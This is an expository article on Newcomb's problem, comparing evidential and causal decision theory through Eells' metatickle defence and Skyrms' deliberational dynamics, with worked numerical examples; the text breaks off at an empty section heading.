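# Eells' continual conditional expected utility maximisation and the urgency of decision in evidential decision theory

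## What do evidential and causal decision theory disagree about in Newcomb's problem?

Continual conditional expected utility maximisation is a rule for deliberation that the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed in 1984. Someone who follows it keeps recalculating how good each of her options is for as long as she deliberates, and treats what she learns about herself along the way as further evidence. Evidential decision theory holds that one should choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility, and Eells meant the rule to defend this view in Newcomb's problem, the case that gives it the most trouble. Brian Skyrms had argued in 1982 that an evidential reasoner who thinks the problem over may end up stuck between the options. Eells replied by appealing to the urgency of decision. As Huttegger (2023) describes the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an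 agent who cares how soon she decides will avoid indecision in the later stages of her deliberation, and will then take the option that causal decision theorists recommend.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 paper. An agent has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

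The difficulty comes from how a predictor decided what to put in the opaque box. Some time ago he forecast her choice, and she has good reason to think him reliable. He put the million in the box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, and she knows all this.

Write A1 for taking one box, A2 for taking both, and M for the proposition that the million is in the opaque box. In dollars, the payoffs are:

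| | M: the million is in the box | Not M: the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| A1: take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A2: take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In each column of the table, the lower figure is 1,000 more than the upper one. Taking both boxes is therefore the dominant act, meaning it is better than every alternative in every state. This seems to be a sufficient reason to take both, but people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

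An argument from dominance, though, needs states that are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her table of outcomes has the same structure as Newcomb's, but she wrongly treats passing and failing as independent of whether she studies.

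The two theories disagree about which kind of independence states should have from acts. A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on it, and probabilistically independent if learning of the act would not change how likely the state is. The student's states are neither. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally but not probabilistically independent of her choice, which has no influence on whether the million is there but is excellent evidence about it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, bases its account of both theories on this difference, with evidential decision theorists wanting states that are probabilistically independent of the acts and causal decision theorists wanting states that are causally independent of them.

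### Two formulas for expected utility

Both camps use the same ingredients. An act is one of the options open to the agent. A state is a way the world might be, so far as that bears on what she will get. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much she wants it; here it is simplest to let utility equal dollars. Probabilities are her degrees of belief. The conditional probability of a state S given an act A is

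P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

which makes sense only if P(A) is above zero. An act's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and each outcome counts in proportion to a probability. The quarrel is over which probability.

Evidential decision theory has its classic statement in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its adherents weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. With u for utility, the conditional expected utility of an act in Newcomb's problem is

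V(A) = u(A and M) × P(M | A) + u(A and not M) × P(not M | A).

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Its adherents use the plain, unconditional probability of the state:

U(A) = u(A and M) × P(M) + u(A and not M) × P(not M).

The student would choose badly if she applied this second formula to "I pass" and "I fail". David Lewis's version of the theory prevents this by requiring each state to be what he called a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. For the student, one such hypothesis is that she will pass if she studies and fail if she doesn't. Under that hypothesis studying may well be the better act, so not studying no longer dominates. The restriction changes nothing for the agent with the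 two boxes, because the million is either there whatever she does or missing whatever she does, and M and its negation already cover both possibilities. Other causal theorists, including Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and Skyrms, wrote the formula differently, but they all reach Lewis's answer in Newcomb's problem.

Now suppose that the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way the agent chooses. Then P(M | A1) = 0.9 and P(M | A2) = 0.1. Huttegger works the evidential formula through with these numbers:

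V(A1) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(A2) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The evidential reasoner takes one box because doing so has a much higher conditional expected utility. Let p be the causal reasoner's probability for M. Then U(A1) = 1,000,000p, while U(A2) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both boxes therefore has the higher expected utility by exactly 1,000, however confident she is that the million is there.

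Both reasoners agree that the choice has no effect on the box and that taking one box would be very good evidence that the million is in it. They disagree about whether to judge an act A by V(A), which measures how welcome the news would be that one is going to do A, or by U(A), which measures how much good doing A can be expected to achieve. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, which first appeared in 1981, complained that the older, noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside one's control.

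Causal theorists argue that the agent should take both boxes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a case in which a friend of the agent helped to prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave her better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or contains the million. The agent knows what a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would tell her, so it seems odd to do the opposite because she knows less. Defenders of one-boxing reply that people who take one box get rich, and anybody who wants money should want to be among them. Causal theorists answer that the one-boxers were lucky in their options. They had a choice between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. People who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make them rich. Philosophers have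 disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

Some evidential theorists accept taking one box. However, the *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for the reissue of Eells' book on the subject, records that Jeffrey thought the causal answer, taking both boxes, was right. Eells agreed. They wanted to keep the evidential formula, partly because it uses only probabilities and utilities and needs no account of what causes what. They hoped to show that the formula, properly applied, also favours taking both boxes.

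### The evidential gap

How much would have to change for that to happen? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Since an empty opaque box is worth nothing to someone who takes only that box,

V(A1) = 1,000,000 × P(M | A1).

Someone who takes both boxes gets the 1,000 in any case, and the million on top if it is there:

V(A2) = 1,000,000 × P(M | A2) + 1,000.

Call the difference between the two conditional probabilities the evidential gap, and write it d:

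d = P(M | A1) − P(M | A2).

The gap says how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing as news about the million. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(A1) − V(A2) = 1,000,000d − 1,000.

The two acts tie when d = 0.001. The evidential reasoner takes one box if d is higher and both if it is lower. With the nine-in-ten predictor, d is 0.8 and the equation gives 799,000, which matches the difference between 900,000 and 101,000.

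The threshold is very low. If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices and is right with probability r, then d = 2r − 1, and the two options tie at r = 0.5005. An evidential reasoner will therefore leave the thousand dollars behind even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. She will take both boxes only if her choice gives her almost no evidence about what is in the opaque box.

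Her choice depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, not on how confident she is of the million. Suppose she gives M a probability of 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.9895 if she takes both. She is almost sure the money is there, but d is only 0.0005. V(A1) is then 990,000 and V(A2) is 990,500, so she takes both boxes on evidential grounds.

The threshold of 0.001 is the ratio of the stakes, a thousand to a million, and it can be much higher in more realistic cases. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example inspired by the tobacco industry. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. A person values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10, and she thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely if she smokes and 20 per cent likely if she does not. Smoking then has a conditional expected utility of −7 and abstaining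 has one of −2, so the evidential reasoner abstains, although she believes smoking would do her some good and no harm. By the same algebra as before, the advantage of abstaining is 10 times the gap between the two probabilities, minus 1. The gap here is 0.6, and the options would tie at 0.1. Such cases matter to the dispute because nobody has met Newcomb's predictor, but it is quite ordinary to believe that an act and a misfortune have a common cause.

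### Probabilities for one's own acts

The definition of conditional probability has P(A) in its denominator, so an evidential reasoner who uses it must have, before she decides, some degree of belief that she will take one box and some that she will take both. If x is her current probability of taking both boxes, P(A2), then P(A1) is 1 − x.

An act probability of this kind is the agent's forecast of her own choice. If x is 0.3, she thinks it 30 per cent likely that her deliberation will end with her taking both boxes. She has not yet decided, and she does not plan to choose at random. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes how such forecasts change. When the agent finds that an act looks better than her situation as a whole, she becomes more motivated to do it. She takes her present motives as a sign of her final motives,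 so she raises her probability that she will do it.

In Newcomb's problem a forecast about herself is also a forecast about the box, because her overall probability for the million is an average of the two conditional ones:

P(M) = (1 − x) × P(M | A1) + x × P(M | A2).

With the nine-in-ten predictor, if the agent is evenly torn, with x at 0.5, her probability for the million is 0.5. If she leans towards one box and x falls to 0.2, that probability rises to 0.74. If she leans towards both and x rises to 0.8, it falls to 0.26. Noticing which way she is leaning gives her evidence about what the predictor foresaw, even though her leaning has no effect on the money.

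Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can sensibly assign probabilities to her own acts. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, excludes these probabilities from any adequate model of decision because they play no part in the choice. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that nobody can treat an act as under her control and at the same time predict whether she will do it. Joyce rejects this view, and Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace much of his disagreement with Levi to different uses of words such as "belief" and "intention". Skyrms, Eells and Huttegger all let the agent have act probabilities, and their models of deliberation describe how x changes.

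However, a change in x alone does not change which act evidential theory recommends. If x moves from 0.8 to 0.2 and back, the agent's probability for the million moves with it, but as long as P(M | A1) stays at 0.9 and P(M | A2) at 0.1, the gap between them is 0.8 and taking one box has the higher expected utility by 799,000. Her ranking of the acts can reverse only if the two conditional probabilities move closer together as she deliberates. Eells believed that they would, because an agent who came to know her own beliefs and desires would learn little more from her act. If he was right, an evidential reasoner who deliberates long enough could come to take both boxes.

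## How was self-knowledge supposed to lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes?

Eells' idea is easiest to follow in the case of the smoking gene, a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher asked people to take seriously in the late 1950s. Jeffrey put numbers on it in a later chapter, *Decision*, where the gene has a good form and a bad one. A person with the bad form smokes with probability 0.9, and a person with the good form with probability 0.5. The chance of cancer is 0.2 with the bad form and 0.01 with the good form, whether or not the person smokes.

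A smoker who thinks it 30 per cent likely that she has the bad form of the gene will put her probability of cancer at 0.093 if she carries on and 0.025 if she quits. On Jeffrey's utility scale, carrying on is worth 5 more than quitting if she stays free of cancer and 1 more if she gets it, so it is the dominant act. Its conditional expected utility is nevertheless 1.8 lower than that of quitting, because carrying on would be evidence that she has the bad form.

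Now suppose she takes a genetic test. Whatever she does, her probability of cancer is 0.2 if she has the bad form of the gene and 0.01 if she has the good form. Carrying on comes out ahead in both cases, by 4.2 with the bad form and 4.96 with the good. Either result reverses her evidential ranking, since she already knows what her smoking would have indicated. A fact screens off an act from a state when, given that fact, the act gives no further evidence about the state. Here the form of her gene screens off smoking from cancer.

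She has to learn the result, not just see that carrying on would look better whichever result she got. As Jeffrey points out, she holds neither of these judgements until she is sure which form she has, and until then her probabilities favour quitting.

Few smokers have such a test result, but some might have a symptom. Suppose the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a peculiar craving. A woman who notices the craving already knows what she could have inferred from lighting a cigarette. Philosophers call such a symptom a tickle. In Huttegger's example for Newcomb's problem, the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. If she feels it, she is sure of the million, and if she doesn't, she is sure the box is empty. Either way, taking the other box as well is worth another 1,000 to her, so evidential theory recommends it.

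### From the tickle to the metatickle

Nobody has reason to expect a tickle in the finger. Eells argued, in an article of 1981 and a book of 1982, that a sophisticated agent always has something that does the same work, namely a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires. This proposition is the metatickle, T. Let A be an act, S the state she cares about, and C the common cause. His argument then needs four premises:

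1. C lies behind both the act and the state.
2. C influences a rational agent's act only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which that act is the best one, and she believes this.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. C accounts for the whole correlation, so that given C, or given its absence, the act and the state are independent.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in probabilities. If C works only through beliefs and desires, then once those are fixed it makes no difference to the act:

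P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

An agent who knows her beliefs and desires gives T a probability of 1, so she can leave it out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C).

Independence runs in both directions. If the common cause tells her nothing about her act, her act tells her nothing about the common cause:

P(C | A) = P(C | not A).

Her act could have been evidence about the state only by being evidence about C. It no longer is, and therefore

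P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

The state is now probabilistically as well as causally independent of what she does. The evidential and causal formulas therefore give the same results, and taking both boxes, the dominant act, has the higher expected utility.

A small model, which is not Eells' own, illustrates the effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half of the people who face the problem have attitudes that favour one box and half have attitudes that favour both. The predictor reads these attitudes without error, and people act on them nine times in ten. Someone who knows nothing about her own attitudes then has the familiar probabilities of getting the million, 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so her evidential gap is 0.8. Someone who knows that her attitudes favour one box is sure of the million whatever she does, because the predictor went by her attitudes and not by her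 act. Her gap is zero, and V(A2) is higher than V(A1) by 1,000. Someone who knows that her attitudes favour both boxes has the same gap and the same difference in V, but she is sure the opaque box is empty.

Huttegger finds it reasonable to assume a common cause, because something about the agent must let the predictor forecast her choice. Eells assumes that this cause influences her act through her beliefs and desires because, in both decision theories, these determine what a rational agent does. One objection is that a gene might instead affect the rule by which she decides. Khan quotes Eells' reply that the agent believes her rationality comes from her training, her genetic make-up and so on, and that this influence will be "overwhelming" compared with that of the common cause.

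In the introduction to *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells said that evidential theory gives the same prescriptions as causal decision theory and the principle of dominance, in the alleged counterexamples "and in general".

### Jeffrey's version

Jeffrey reached the same conclusion in 1981 without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has "at the end of deliberation", not on those she started with. Her act may be excellent evidence about the state at the start, but by the end she has taken that evidence into account, and the act adds nothing to what she can learn from her final attitudes. Huttegger compares a metatickle of this sort to a sufficient statistic, a summary that leaves nothing more to learn from the data.

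Jeffrey applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, and Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives the figures. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both do, each serves 4 years, and if neither does, each serves 1. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10. Confessing is the dominant act. But for a prisoner who expects the other to do whatever she does, silence has a conditional expected utility near −1 and confession one near −4, so silence is the rational choice under evidential theory.

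Now suppose she knows her decision before she acts on it. If she has decided to confess, she is nearly sure that he will confess too, so she expects about −4 from confessing and about −10 from silence. If she has decided to stay silent, she is nearly sure that he will be silent too, so she expects about 0 from confessing and about −1 from silence. Confessing looks better either way. Jeffrey made this into a test of whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it.

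His version assumes less than Eells' does. It claims only that knowing one's decision makes the act itself uninformative, and it needs no hypothesis about how genes or predictors work. Khan observes that in both versions the screening off comes from the agent's ability to anticipate her own choice.

### Does the common cause work through reasons?

Much of the appeal of Eells' argument comes from the analogy between the smoker and the person with the boxes, which Talbott (1987) rejects in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*. In the standard problem, the predictor predicts what the agent will decide. Talbott argues that a choice under genetic influence corresponds to a different problem, in which the predictor makes her forecasts come true by interfering with the decision. He thinks that evidential and causal theory, properly qualified, diverge only in the standard problem. If he is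 right, Eells' argument could succeed completely for the smoker and still give the person with the boxes no reason to take both.

A defender can fall back on Jeffrey's version or weaken the causal assumptions. Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober weakened the assumptions in *Common causes and decision theory* (1986). They dropped the premise that act and state are independent given the common cause, a pattern philosophers call a conjunctive fork. They presented the remaining assumptions as being about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality.

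The defence therefore depends on what a rational deliberator is like. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, finds two central ideas in it: a rational agent knows that her choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she is sufficiently aware of all three. He says that neither is an obvious principle of practical rationality, and it is hard to disagree. People act from habit and mood, and someone can recognise this about herself without making a logical error. If she suspects hidden influences on her choice, she may still learn something from her act even if she already knows all her beliefs and desires.

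### How well must she know herself?

Though a causal theorist, Lewis granted, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, that this defence shows that a Newcomb problem "cannot arise for a fully rational agent", if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be moved by something other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong they are. She can then face a real Newcomb problem, and evidential theory will recommend the wrong choice.

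The small model above gives a rough idea of how much self-knowledge she needs. Suppose introspection leaves her 99 per cent sure that her attitudes favour one box. Her probability for the million is then 0.999 if she takes one box and 0.917 if she takes both. The evidential gap has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.08, but she is indifferent between the acts only at a gap of 0.001, so she still prefers one box, by some 81,000. She would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of her attitudes before she took both. The requirement is much weaker when the payoffs depend less on the state. With stakes like those of the smoker in the previous section, whose options tie at a gap of 0.1, being 99 per cent sure would be enough.

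Huttegger gives two answers to Lewis's complaint. The first is that it applies to every normative theory. A causal reasoner has to distinguish and weigh all the relevant ways outcomes might depend on her acts, and less than ideal people may fail at that too. The second is that philosophers who compare theories as guides to action should compare their best versions, and leave for separate study how far real people can follow them. Huttegger also cites Stalnaker on the assumption that agents have introspective access to their beliefs. Stalnaker remarks that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs, and that nobody has to be able to put them into words.

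These answers justify studying the ideal agent, but evidential theory still demands more of the agent than causal theory does in Newcomb's problem. The causal reasoner takes both boxes however probable she thinks the million is and however poorly she knows herself, while the evidential reasoner in the model needs near-perfect introspection to do the same. Eells himself recognised this concern. Sobel quotes him, from 1985, as saying that it is desirable for a decision theory "to be applicable to less sophisticated agents".

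### Calculation, certainty and choice

Lewis conceded the case of the fully rational agent. Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Comments on Causal Decision Theory* (1984), did not.

One of his objections is that the output of a calculation is not new evidence on which to conditionalise. When the agent works out which act has the higher expected utility, she uses only probabilities and utilities that she already has, so it is unclear why her probability for the million should change.

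The natural reply is that she learns by observing herself. Eells wrote in 1985 of a decision maker who "monitors" her deliberation, and her current leaning towards one box is a contingent fact that she can discover. Huttegger also holds that deliberation, though pure thinking, can leave someone better informed. The reply works for an agent who starts out partly ignorant of herself. But an ideal reasoner who had always known her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and had drawn every consequence from them, would have nothing to discover. The defender therefore has to describe an agent who lacks full self-knowledge at the start but is ideal enough to reach it.

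Seidenfeld also argued that a metatickle has nothing to do when the predictor is infallible. The algebra bears him out. If the agent is certain that the predictor has made no mistake, then P(A2 and M) = 0. Adding a further condition cannot turn a probability of zero into a positive one, so P(A2 and M and T) = 0 as well. For any T that leaves both acts possible, it follows that

P(M | A2 and T) = 0,

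and by the same reasoning P(M | A1 and T) = 1. The evidential gap is 1 before she learns about herself and 1 afterwards, and one-boxing stays ahead by 999,000.

The predictor's fallibility alone does not remove the trouble, though a defender may rightly point out that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem makes the predictor reliable, not infallible. In the model, self-knowledge closed the gap because people sometimes act against their attitudes, and all the predictor's errors come from those occasions. The more closely the agent's act follows her attitudes, the more nearly T settles what she will do.

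This leads to the objection that full self-knowledge threatens choice. If an agent knows her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and knows that she will follow the rule, she can work out what she will do. The alternative then has probability zero, so its conditional expected utility is undefined and she cannot compare the two acts.

Fisher's smoker does not have this difficulty. Even if she is certain she has the bad form of the gene, her probability of carrying on is only 0.9, so both conditional probabilities are well defined. But Jeffrey came to think that she is finding out how her mind "is already made up" more than she is making it up, that quitting and carrying on are therefore not really options for her, and that Newcomb problems may not be proper decision problems at all. Screening off is easy to get for someone who regards her conduct as the effect of a gene, but harder for someone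 who regards it as the result of her reasons, because knowing those reasons is nearly knowing the act.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) holds that foresight of this kind doesn't make an agent less free. Her beliefs about her immediately available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence outweighing any earlier correlation between act and state. She is free to believe what she likes about what she will do, because she will act as she believes. Eells and Jeffrey could accept this account of choice, but Joyce uses it to argue that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to evidential theory.

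Eells and Jeffrey avoided probabilities of zero more simply, by letting the agent be only almost certain of her act. She might decide on one act but, through some mishap, perform another. Both conditional probabilities are then defined, but the value of the act she has decided against depends entirely on what such a mishap would indicate.

### Slips between decision and act

Bas van Fraassen found a case that exploits this. His prisoners are like Jeffrey's, except that each thinks she might fail to carry out her decision, and that whatever made her slip would probably make the other prisoner slip too. She can't tell from her decision whether she will slip. But if she has decided to confess and ends up silent, her silence is a sign that the other prisoner is silent too.

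Some invented figures show how little it takes. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess and is nearly sure that he has done the same. Each of them carries out such a decision 99 times in 100, and if she slips, he slips with probability s. Should she end up silent, he is silent with probability s, so the value of silence is

−10(1 − s) − 1s = −10 + 9s.

Confessing is worth about −4, so silence has the higher conditional expected utility whenever s is above two thirds, even though the prisoner knows exactly what her own beliefs, desires and decision are. Making slips rarer doesn't change this, because the value of silence is calculated on the supposition that a slip has occurred.

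Sobel reports that this example had turned Jeffrey against his own proposal by 1983. Sobel doubts that the example is plausible. A cerebral haemorrhage might stop a prisoner from confessing, and a secret dose of a truth drug might make her confess against her decision, but she has no reason to think that these things would happen to her if and only if they happened to the other prisoner. A change of mind would not count, because her decision is assumed to be final. He adds that the example need not be plausible, because a possible case is enough to refute a general claim. That seems right for a theory of rational choice, though a defender could fairly say that the case has little bearing on ordinary decisions.

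Eells and Sober replied to the example, in a passage Armendt quotes at length, that the agent should believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome, given what her reasons favour. In their view, if she believed that her act would be made to fit the correlation however she deliberated, standards of rational decision would not apply to her problem. They held that where slips only partly enforce the correlation, causal theory does better only to the extent that those standards do not apply.

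Armendt calls his own version of the requirement symmetric fallibility. It first covers the situations in which the agent has her actual beliefs and desires and the other prisoner confesses. Among these, it must be exactly as probable that she decides on silence but slips into confessing as that she decides to confess but slips into silence. The same must hold when the other prisoner keeps silent. Slips then add as much to the probability of each act, in each state, as they take away, so the act carries the same evidence as the decision behind it. Van Fraassen's prisoners violate the condition because, when the other prisoner confesses, she is more likely to have slipped into confessing with him than to have slipped into silence on her own.

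He agrees that standards of rational choice have no point for someone whose act is inevitable whatever she decides. But only an extreme failure of symmetry makes an act inevitable in this way, and he doubts that applying those standards can be more or less appropriate. Even if it could, evidential theory would still go wrong in problems where deliberation is largely appropriate. The figures above support him, since that prisoner's decision controls her act 99 times in 100. She has every reason to deliberate carefully, and evidential theory still favours silence. It seems that the defence needs slips to be random but rationality does not require it.

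### How does she come to know her final attitudes?

Huttegger thinks the most glaring gap remains even if we set the slips aside and grant Eells an ideally rational agent whose choice depends only on her beliefs and desires. In his view, neither Eells nor Jeffrey properly explained how she gets the self-knowledge she needs. It is unclear whether the attitudes in the metatickle are the ones she starts with or ones that arise as she deliberates. If only the final attitudes count, it is also unclear how they develop from the initial ones and whether they could be anything at all. Huttegger acknowledges that Eells considered several possibilities in his longer treatments, including a distinction between conscious and unconscious beliefs.

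The question is pressing because learning T can make T false. Suppose the woman in the model discovers that her attitudes favour one box. This discovery closes the evidential gap, so her attitudes now favour both boxes, and T, which did the screening off, is no longer true of her. If the predictor went by her initial attitudes, she can be sure of the million and take the extra thousand. If he went by the attitudes she would end with, her discovery was out of date as soon as she used it, and she has to examine her attitudes again.

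So the defence must treat deliberation as a process, with a rule for how an agent's probabilities and inclination to act change each time she examines herself. Eells and Jeffrey described how the process was supposed to end, with the agent almost certain of what she will do and her act giving her no further evidence about the box. Skyrms tried to derive that ending from a rule for the intermediate steps, and found that an evidential deliberator may never reach it.

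## Why does Skyrms' deliberator end up undecided?

Skyrms first gave his argument in "Causal Decision Theory" (1982) and returned to it in *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). He granted Eells and Jeffrey that an agent's act tells her less about the box as she gets to know herself. He then added a rule for how her inclinations change while she deliberates, and worked out where she would end up. Harper (1993) writes in *Dynamic Deliberation* that Skyrms' long study of deliberation began with this comparison of evidential and causal deliberators, and that its results undercut the claim that the two theories could be trusted to agree.

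### The feedback loop

Skyrms represents an undecided agent by the probabilities she gives to her own acts. In Newcomb's problem, a single number x, her probability of taking both boxes, is enough. Huttegger describes how, on Skyrms' view, x can keep changing without news from outside. The agent's act probabilities give her evidence about the box, because if she is likely to take one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it. This evidence may change the expected utilities of her acts. Since she knows that she chooses by expected utility, those utilities give her evidence about what she will do. She therefore revises her act probabilities, and if the revision gives her new evidence about the box, she repeats the process.

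Huttegger's reason for going through more than one round of deliberation is Joyce's requirement that a fully rational decision be made with all the available information. Skyrms had a related reason. He generalised a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, according to which a Bayesian agent will think it best to learn before she chooses, provided that learning costs her nothing. Skyrms attached the same proviso to deliberation, which should continue, in words Harper quotes, "processing costs permitting".

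The loop also depends on calculation yielding new evidence, which Seidenfeld denies. Skyrms conceded that learning of this kind is hard to model because "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". He hoped to ease the worry with general results about coherent learning that don't depend on how the learning works. Harper shows that the difficulty is real, because in one of Skyrms' models of a game, Jeffrey's standard rule for updating on uncertain evidence could reproduce two successive steps only if some conditional probability were 1.2. The argument against Eells doesn't require a solution, though, because Eells' account also requires deliberation to be informative.

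### Skyrms' law of motion

The loop needs a rule for the last step, from expected utilities to act probabilities. Huttegger calls the simplest plausible one Skyrms' law of motion:

- x rises if V(A2) > V(A1);
- x falls if V(A2) < V(A1);
- x stands still if V(A2) = V(A1).

This makes sense for an agent who treats each act's current expected utility as her best estimate of its expected utility when she has finished deliberating.

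The law is the two-act case of a more general requirement. Let the status quo be the agent's present state of indecision, and let its utility be the average of the utilities of her acts, weighted by their current probabilities:

V(status quo) = (1 − x) × V(A1) + x × V(A2).

In Skyrms' phrase, a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when that act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of the acts that are better. With only two acts, the status quo is an average of the two, so one act is better than the status quo exactly when it is better than the other. The law of motion is therefore that the better act becomes more probable.

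The law fixes the direction in which x moves but not its speed. For a definite speed we can use the rule that Skyrms called the Darwin dynamic, because it comes from evolutionary game theory. At each round, the agent multiplies the probability of an act by the ratio of its utility to that of the status quo:

new x = x × V(A2) / V(status quo).

Suppose first that deliberation leaves the two conditional probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, so that the agent learns about the box only by learning about her own acts. If she starts out equally likely to choose either act, V(A1) is 900,000, V(A2) is 101,000 and the status quo is worth 500,500. One round takes x, her probability of taking both boxes, from 0.5 to about 0.10, and the next three take it to 0.012, 0.0014 and 0.00016. Her probability for the million rises from 0.5 towards 0.9, but one-boxing stays ahead by 799,000 throughout, so she keeps moving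 towards it. She ends up taking one box from any starting point except certainty that she will take both.

Deliberation has done very little here. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that an agent of this kind ends with the same beliefs as one who picks the act and then conditions on having done it, and differs only in how it reaches them.

### What happens when the gap closes

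A model with fixed conditional probabilities leaves out Eells' idea that self-knowledge brings those probabilities closer together. Skyrms added this idea by assuming that the evidential gap, d, is a continuous function of x that shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. An agent who is nearly certain what she will do has little left to learn from her act.

Skyrms took this idea from the people he was criticising. Jeffrey had written that a prisoner who knows her own decision knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting. Eells accepted the point in his reply to Skyrms. Huttegger quotes Eells as saying that at the moment of choice the probability of A2 will naturally be "either very close to 1 or very close to 0".

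In Khan's more specific version, both conditional probabilities approach 1 as the agent becomes sure of taking one box, and 0 as she becomes sure of taking two. In either case she grows certain of what the predictor foresaw, and neither act would then change her mind much.

Skyrms' argument needs no particular formula for the gap, but an invented one makes it easier to follow. Let

d = 3.2x(1 − x).

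This gives the familiar gap of 0.8 when she is evenly torn and no gap at all when she is certain either way. The advantage of one-boxing, which is 1,000,000d − 1,000, becomes

V(A1) − V(A2) = 3,200,000x(1 − x) − 1,000.

The acts tie when x(1 − x) = 0.0003125, which happens at x ≈ 0.0003 and again at x ≈ 0.9997. The law of motion then settles which way x moves everywhere else:

| x, her probability of taking both boxes | V(A1) − V(A2) | What x does |
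|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.0003 | negative | rises |
| 0.0003 | zero | stands still |
| between 0.0003 and 0.9997 | positive | falls |
| 0.9997 | zero | stands still |
| between 0.9997 and 1 | negative | rises |

An agent who starts with x at 0.5 leans towards one-boxing, which is ahead by 799,000. By the time x has fallen to 0.01, she knows so much about her own inclinations that the lead is down to about 30,700. It shrinks to about 2,200 at 0.001 and disappears at 0.0003. If x fell further, to 0.0001, taking both boxes would be ahead by 680, because the evidence she would get from one-boxing would be worth less to her than the thousand dollars. She would then lean back towards two boxes until x returned to 0.0003.

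The resting point at 0.0003 is therefore stable, because x moves back towards it from either side. It is also a mixed equilibrium, meaning that deliberation stops while both acts still have positive probability. The other tie, at 0.9997, is unstable. If x is slightly lower, one-boxing is ahead and x falls to 0.0003, whereas if x is slightly higher, two-boxing is ahead and x rises to 1. Certainty of taking both boxes (x = 1) is also stable.

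Certainty of taking one box is not stable. Under the Darwin dynamic, an agent who is certain of taking one box (x = 0) would stay certain, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. But if she has the slightest doubt, two-boxing looks better and the doubt grows. So every agent who starts strictly between 0 and 0.9997 ends up almost certain that she will take one box but, in Skyrms' words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

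The closing gap also slows her down. To run the Darwin dynamic we need to know how probable the million is as well as the size of the gap. Suppose, in keeping with Khan's version, that her probability for the million always equals her probability of taking one box. Starting from 0.5, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | x if the gap stays at 0.8 | x if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
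| 1 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.00016 | 0.047 |

Because the difference between the acts keeps shrinking, she needs more than three hundred further rounds to get x below 0.001. The pace depends on the rule chosen for the illustration, but any rule driven by that difference slows down as it disappears.

Only the exact positions of the ties depend on the formula. If the gap is above 0.001 at some value of x in the middle, it must pass through 0.001 at least once on each side, because it is zero at both ends and changes continuously. Between 0 and the lowest such crossing, taking both boxes is ahead, so x rises away from zero. An agent who starts in the middle, with the gap above 0.001, leans towards taking one box, so x falls away from certainty of taking both. But x stops falling at the first point below her start where the acts tie, so she never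 becomes certain of taking one box either.

### How the payoffs move the resting points

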